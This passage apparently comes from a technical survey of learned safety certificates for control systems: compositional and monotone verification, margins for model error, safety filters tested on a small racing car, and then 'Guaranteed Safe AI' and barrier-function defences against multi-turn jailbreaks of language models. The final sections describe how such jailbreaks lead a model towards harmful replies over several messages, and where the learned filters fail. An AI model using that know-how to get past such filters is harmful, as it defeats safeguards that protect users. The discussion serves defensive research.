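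Vᵢ(next state) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ Vⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ|

The sum runs over part i and its neighbours, dᵢ is an outside disturbance, and ψ sets how strongly the disturbance counts. The weights γᵢⱼ show how much each neighbour matters. For every part, the weights must add up to at most 1 − ε, where ε is fixed between 0 and 1. Control theorists call this limit a small-gain condition.

Suppose each car's weights are 0.5 for itself and 0.4 for the car ahead, a total of 0.9. If the largest value in the line is 10 and there are no disturbances, no car's value can exceed 9 after one step or 8.1 after two. If disturbances add at most 0.2 to a car's value per step, the upper bound on the largest value approaches 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. Neither result depends on the number of cars.

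The learner trains the weights along with the certificates, and rescales them so that the small-gain condition always holds. The verifier then checks one part at a time, with only the states of that part and its neighbours as inputs. The rounds mentioned earlier were two for platoons of vehicles, three for drone formations and six for microgrids.

Parts with the same dynamics and the same arrangement of neighbours can share a certificate, so the verifier has to check only one part of each type. With shared certificates, training and verification took about 1,100 seconds whether the platoon had 10 vehicles or 50. Retraining and verifying every part took about 1,770 seconds with 10 vehicles and exceeded the four-hour limit with 50. The largest system by number of variables was a microgrid of 50 inverters with three state variables each, or 150 in total.

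The certificates limit how far each part can stray, but this does not by itself rule out a collision. In one simulation with the original controller, a disturbance grew by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. With the retrained controller, that factor stayed just below 1.

The savings depend on the system having repeated parts, which must have identical dynamics in the basic version. An extension allows the parts' parameters to vary within a known range if the dynamics are linear in those parameters and the certificates are convex. Zhou and colleagues also learn the dynamics from data, so their proof requires a known limit on how fast the true dynamics can change between the sampled states.

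A follow-up, *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026), allows each part to receive its neighbours' states late. The certificate must then cover recent histories as well as current states, which can multiply the number of inputs. The method checks only histories that the system can reach from a given starting set, and uses counterexamples only to repair a certificate that fails.

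Verification took about 380 seconds for both 10 and 50 vehicles, and about 2,000 seconds for both 6 and 50 inverters. Without certificate sharing, it took about 4,700 seconds for 10 vehicles and exceeded the five-hour limit for 50. Every test timed out when the verifier had to check all histories instead of only the reachable ones, so the proof's reliability depends on the estimate of which histories are reachable.

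### Systems that preserve order

In a monotone system, raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Traffic can behave this way, since more cars on one stretch of road now mean at least as many on every stretch a moment later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this property to check a whole box of states from two of its corners.

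They also require the unsafe set to be upper-closed, meaning that raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. For example, the states that exceed a limit on traffic density form such a set. They prove that if such a system is safe, it has a certificate V that never falls when a state variable rises, so the search can be limited to these certificates without excluding any safe system of this type.

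Forward invariance is then easy to check on a box. If V is positive at the lowest corner, it is positive throughout the box, so no state there is in the certified set. Otherwise, the program simulates one step from the highest corner. If V is zero or below at the resulting state, it is zero or below after one step from any state in the box.

Suppose two stretches of road hold x₁ and x₂ cars, each between 0 and 10, and the numbers change as follows:

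next x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 1

next x₂ = 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1

Let V(x) = max(x₁, x₂) − 5.9. In the box where x₁ and x₂ are both at most 6, the highest corner (6, 6) moves to (5.8, 5.8), where V = −0.1. Checking this one step is enough to verify the box. Two more boxes cover the states where x₁ or x₂ is at least 6, and V is positive at the lowest corner of each. These three boxes are enough, and the same construction needs only n + 1 boxes for n variables, while a grid with two points per axis needs 2ⁿ points.

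The learner uses a monotone network, which preserves the order of its inputs because it is built from non-negative weights, minima and maxima. The loss is the sum of the violations at the corners of the boxes. A loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid, so the method needs no separate verifier. If training does not reach zero loss, the program refines the boxes or considers several time steps at once.

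The largest test, a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators laid out like a power grid, took 13,666 simulator queries and about 13 minutes. Several other tests also took seven more queries than they had variables. A traffic network with 1,000 state variables was harder and took 151,001 queries.

These sizes are far larger than any others in this field, but the oscillator problems may be easy for their size. A state in these problems is unsafe if any one angle is too large, and the network has the largest state variable built in as a feature, so a certificate almost as simple as the one in the traffic example may be enough.

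The comparison with counterexample-guided training is also weak. The baseline solved a two-variable problem in 47.5 seconds but did not converge within 12 hours on the three-variable version. Yang and colleagues' loop handled six variables on other tasks, so the result is better evidence about this baseline than about the method in general.

Many control problems do not preserve order. When the mass in the double integrator approaches its upper bound, the controller brakes, so a higher position leads to a lower velocity. The one-dimensional example does preserve order, but its unsafe set is not upper-closed because the object can leave on either side. Using one certificate for each side would solve that problem. One can also embed any system in a larger monotone one, typically by tracking an upper and a lower limit for each variable, but these limits can drift apart and make the proof fail.

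*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) relaxes the requirement so that only the parts of a system must be monotone, not the whole. The method learns a certificate for each part from the corners of boxes, then combines the certificates through a matrix condition that depends on how the parts are connected. A system can be rewritten as a set of monotone parts if each variable's effect on any other variable never changes sign. A double integrator with a linear controller and no limit on its force meets this condition.

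## What a verified certificate guarantees in use

A verified certificate guarantees that if the system starts in the certified set and a particular controller runs it, the system obeys the safety rule at every later time step. The proof covers only the model that the verifier checked, with that controller, inside one box of states. Real machines differ from their models, so anyone who uses a certificate needs to know how large a difference it can tolerate.

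### What the proof covers

On every Cersyve-9 task except Double Integrator and Lane Keep, the proof applies to a fitted network that replaces the true dynamics, the true safety rule or both. For most of the nonlinear systems, Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict the change in state, using simulations with random starting states and random control inputs. Like certificate pre-training, this minimizes the average error but does not limit the largest error.

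Yang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that it does not affect the benchmark, because one can treat the fitted system as the system to be controlled. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, but it does not help an engineer who wants to use the certificate on a real robot.

Another limit is that the conditions are checked only inside the box of states. If the certified set touches a side of the box, a state there may move outside, where V can still be zero or below. Clement and colleagues exclude this case by defining the dynamics as a map from the box to itself. The two verifier queries do not test whether that is true, though an additional query could. In Preciado's main example, a trajectory that starts at the corner (2, 2) leaves through the top of the box, so his guarantee applies only while trajectories stay inside.

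The proof also does not cover the time between steps. A fast system with a long time step could cross a thin obstacle without being inside it at any step.

### A margin for model error

In the one-dimensional example, a small error in the assumed growth rate can invalidate a certificate. The certificate with b = 1.978 is valid if the distance from the centre grows by 50% per step before the controller's correction. If the true growth is 52%, an object at 1.978 moves to 2.007, outside the certified set, and breaks the safety rule at the eighth step. The smaller certificate, with b = 1.889, remains valid under the same error because its outermost state moves inward to 1.871.

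More generally, suppose the true next state is never further than ε from the model's prediction f(x), and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. The error can then raise V at the next state by at most Lε, so a stronger version of forward invariance is enough:

V(x) ≤ 0 implies V(f(x)) ≤ −Lε

In the example, L is 1. The certificate with b = 1.889 has a slack of 0.056, and the error moves the next state by at most 0.038. With b = 1.978, the slack is only 0.011, but the error moves the next state by as much as 0.040.

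A mixed-integer verifier can check the stronger condition, which includes a margin, if the user changes one number in the query. Clement and colleagues mention this option but do not use it. Without a margin, the training loop stops at the first certificate that passes, which may have almost no slack.

Preciado derived a similar condition for contraction metrics. His systems run in continuous time, so the model predicts a rate of change instead of a next state. A metric verified on the model also works for the true system if:

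η > μδ₀ + 2mδ₁

Here η is the verified slack, δ₀ bounds the error in the rate of change, and δ₁ bounds that error's derivative, meaning how fast the error varies from state to state. The number μ bounds how fast the metric varies, and m bounds the metric's size.

The error's derivative matters because contraction compares neighbouring trajectories. A constant error moves both trajectories equally, but an error that varies between neighbouring states can push them apart even when it is small. For example, an error of 0.001 × sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1.

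### Why data alone do not supply the bounds

Measurements show the error only at the measured states. Between those states, the error could be larger, and it could have a steep slope, as in the sine example. Ruling this out requires some knowledge of the true system, such as a physical limit on how quickly its behaviour can change from one state to the next.

Preciado showed that a model can fit its training data closely and still be less accurate than the fit suggests. He simulated 12 trajectories of a known system, took 25 noiseless samples from each and fitted a quadratic polynomial to the rates of change. The polynomial matched its training targets with a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, but it differed from the true system by up to 0.0005. The targets were slightly wrong because he had estimated each rate from the positions 0.01 time units before and after the sample. For this system,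 the error in the targets is also a quadratic polynomial, so the fit reproduced it almost perfectly.

The metric had a verified slack of 0.005. The size of the error used up 0.0006 of this and the error's derivative used up 0.0041. About 0.0003 was left, so the guarantee narrowly carried over to the true system. Preciado could calculate bounds on the error and its derivative only because he had constructed the true system himself.

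His condition is also conservative. He added a known error to the same system, and the contraction condition still held at every state he sampled when the error was four times as large as the theorem allows. Because he checked only sampled states, this does not prove that the larger error is safe.

### The safety filter

The verified controller often does something simple, so engineers keep it as the backup in a safety filter and let a more capable "nominal" controller run the machine. The filter applies the nominal controller's action u if V(f(x, u)) ≤ 0, and the backup controller's action otherwise.

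The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the current state is in the certified set. If the filter accepts u, it has already checked that the next state is in the set too. If it rejects u, the backup controller acts, and forward invariance keeps the next state in the set. The system therefore never leaves the set, so it always obeys the safety rule.

This argument holds for any nominal controller, even a large neural network that nobody could verify. In the one-dimensional example with b = 1.978, suppose the nominal controller never pushes at all. From 1.2 the object would drift to 1.8, and the filter allows this. From 1.8 it would drift to 2.7, so the backup controller takes over and moves it to 1.7. The filter keeps overriding the nominal controller until the object is within 1 unit of the centre, then lets it drift again.

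The proof does need other assumptions. Clement and colleagues state that the system must start in the certified set, that the filter must know the true dynamics f, and that the fitted model must match the real system exactly throughout the set under the backup controller. The proof also implicitly assumes that the filter measures the state correctly and that each action takes effect at once.

Clement and colleagues point out that fitting errors affect only the steps on which the backup controller acts, because the filter checks nominal actions with the true dynamics. Where the true dynamics are unknown, the errors also affect steps that use the nominal action. The filter could not be used with the Robot Dog model, which represents the robot and its controller as a single network with no control input and so cannot predict the effect of a different action.

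### RoboRacer in simulation

Clement and colleagues tested the filter on RoboRacer, a one-tenth-scale car, with a certificate they had trained by enumeration. The car's state has four variables, which are its sideways distance from the planned path, its heading error, and the free room on its left and right. The car must stay within the free room and keep its heading error below 0.40 radians, or about 23 degrees. Each step of the model covers 5 centimetres of travel, so the model does not include speed. It also treats the free room on each side as constant.

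The nominal controller followed a planner's paths around the obstacles, and the backup controller steered towards the middle of the free corridor. The simulator, Isaac Sim, models the physics in much more detail than the certificate does. The researchers also disturbed the car's perception of the corridor and its own heading, and delayed its steering by 0.11 seconds. At 2 metres per second, a car covers four of the model's steps in that time. To compensate for the delay, the filter predicted where the car would be when the new command took effect and checked the action from there.

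| Controller | Runs with a collision | Share of steps with intervention | Smallest distance to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | 5 of 5 | 0% | −0.07 m ± 0.04 |
| Backup only | 4 of 5 | 100% | −0.04 m ± 0.06 |
| With filter | 0 of 5 | 58% ± 26 | 0.68 m ± 0.68 |

A negative distance means a collision. If the filter and the backup controller were equally safe, a result this favourable to the filter would occur about once in 42 comparisons, so the improvement is probably real. Five runs give much less information about how safe the filtered car is. Even with no collisions in those runs, its true collision rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

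A car that starts in the certified set and behaves like the model cannot collide under the backup controller, so in the four simulated runs that ended in collisions, the car either started outside the set or departed from the model. One likely reason is that the assumption of constant free room failed. When an obstacle comes into view, the room on one side suddenly shrinks, which can put the car outside the certified set without any steering error.

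The filter braked the car if the predicted state was outside the certified set or the car exceeded its operating limits. The proof does not cover braking because the model has no speed variable. Braking is still a sensible fallback, since a stopped car cannot hit a fixed obstacle, but the car needs some distance to stop. Clement and colleagues do not separately report how often the filter braked, and they did not test the nominal controller with the braking rule alone. The results therefore support the combination of planner, filter and braking, but do not show how much the certificate contributed.

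### The drive on a real track

The researchers then ran the same certificate on the physical car, on a track it had not driven before. They show one run without obstacles and one with six. In the second run, the car left its reference path to avoid the obstacles and then returned towards it. The planner chose which side to pass on, and the filter accepted or replaced each steering command.

Clement and colleagues report no safety violations on the track. The test shows that the filter can run on a real car, since each decision needs only a few evaluations of small networks and formulas. But two runs are too few to establish a collision rate, and they did no obstacle run with the filter switched off.

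### The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal

The car's designers could start from equations of motion. No such equations exist for an AI system that gives advice or writes software, or for the people it affects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers should still provide quantitative safety guarantees for such systems. Abate, whose group developed many of the early verified certificates, is a co-author.

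The proposal has three components, and each has a counterpart in the training loop. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, as f does for a robot. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, as h does. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails. The proposal does not specify how developers train the AI system, so a counterexample-guided learner is optional. The paper does mention verified inductive synthesis as a useful idea for training components.

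The guarantee again depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include a measure of its own uncertainty so that the guarantee can account for it. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A proof that the system is safe on the model then gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it is safe in reality. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000, so the model has to be extremely accurate to support a strong guarantee over many steps.

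They also rank possible components by how much safety each would provide. World models range from level 0 to 5, with a trained black-box simulator at level 1. Verifiers range from level 0 to 10, with sound formal proofs at level 9. On these scales, a Cersyve-9 certificate for a nonlinear task combines one of the strongest kinds of verifier with one of the weakest kinds of world model.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system could carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to plan in, in which case sufficiently accurate models should be possible. Even if they are right, such a model might be far too large for a verifier to handle. The proofs described so far involve at most a few hundred neurons and a handful of state variables, except where a system has a special structure.

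Safety can also be hard to specify. A formula can define a car collision, but specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a detailed model of what happens after someone follows the advice, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

Unlike the RoboRacer filter, the proposal's example of a self-driving car includes monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a simpler specification and weaker assumptions that takes over if they do not. Such a monitor would detect that the free room had changed. However, the paper sets out a research programme and does not build a system, so all three components are still missing for general AI systems.

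### Barrier functions for conversations

Hanjiang Hu and Changliu Liu, two of the researchers behind Cersyve-9, have applied barrier functions to language models. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) addresses attacks that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages, each of which may look harmless. It treats the conversation as a controlled system in which the user's messages are the control inputs.

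A conversation has no known state, so the method learns one. A pre-trained network turns each message and each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A second network updates a hidden state x after every message u, and a third predicts the embedding of the reply. Another language model scores the replies for safety, and the method trains a predictor h(x, u) on these scores. The value of h is the probability that the next reply will be unsafe minus the probability of the most likely safe score, so a negative value means "safe".

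The barrier function is the worst value of h over all the messages that a user might reasonably send next:

φ(x) = max over u of h(x, u) + η

Here η is a safety margin. If φ(x) < 0, no single message should produce an unsafe reply from state x. In use, the filter computes h for each arriving message and blocks the message if h is too high. Blocking replaces the backup controller, since the filter has no safe action of its own to apply.

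Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation stays safe if φ is negative at the current state and remains negative after every possible message. The theorem applies to the learned dynamics, so it holds for the language model only to the extent that those dynamics are accurate. Its conditions also involve a maximum over all reasonable messages, which nobody can list. The researchers therefore assume that the messages in their attack data are the worst possible, and train h to meet the conditions on that data.

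The method uses the attack conversations as a fixed supply of likely counterexamples. Unlike the loop for safety certificates, it has no formal verifier to check the conditions at other states and messages. A new attack stronger than those in the data would break the assumption. *TRACE* (2026), which uses the filter as a baseline, reports that the training conversations came from four attack methods directed at a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. *TRACE* applies the filter to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose replies may follow different dynamics.

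Adding a verifier would be difficult because sentence embeddings typically have hundreds of dimensions, while the systems in Cersyve-9 have at most six state variables. Even a successful proof would cover only the learned state model and the learned definition of "unsafe".

The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Hu and colleagues report that it defends against multi-turn attacks better than safety training, safety prompts and lightweight filter models, and balances safety and helpfulness better.

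*BarrierSteer* (2026) instead works inside the language model, using classifiers of its internal activations as barrier functions and shifting the activations towards regions they classify as safe. In one test, replacing the five-layer classifiers with linear ones more than tripled the rate of harmful replies, so the shape of the learned boundary matters. These results also come from tests on examples, and the paper leaves making the learned barriers more robust to future work.
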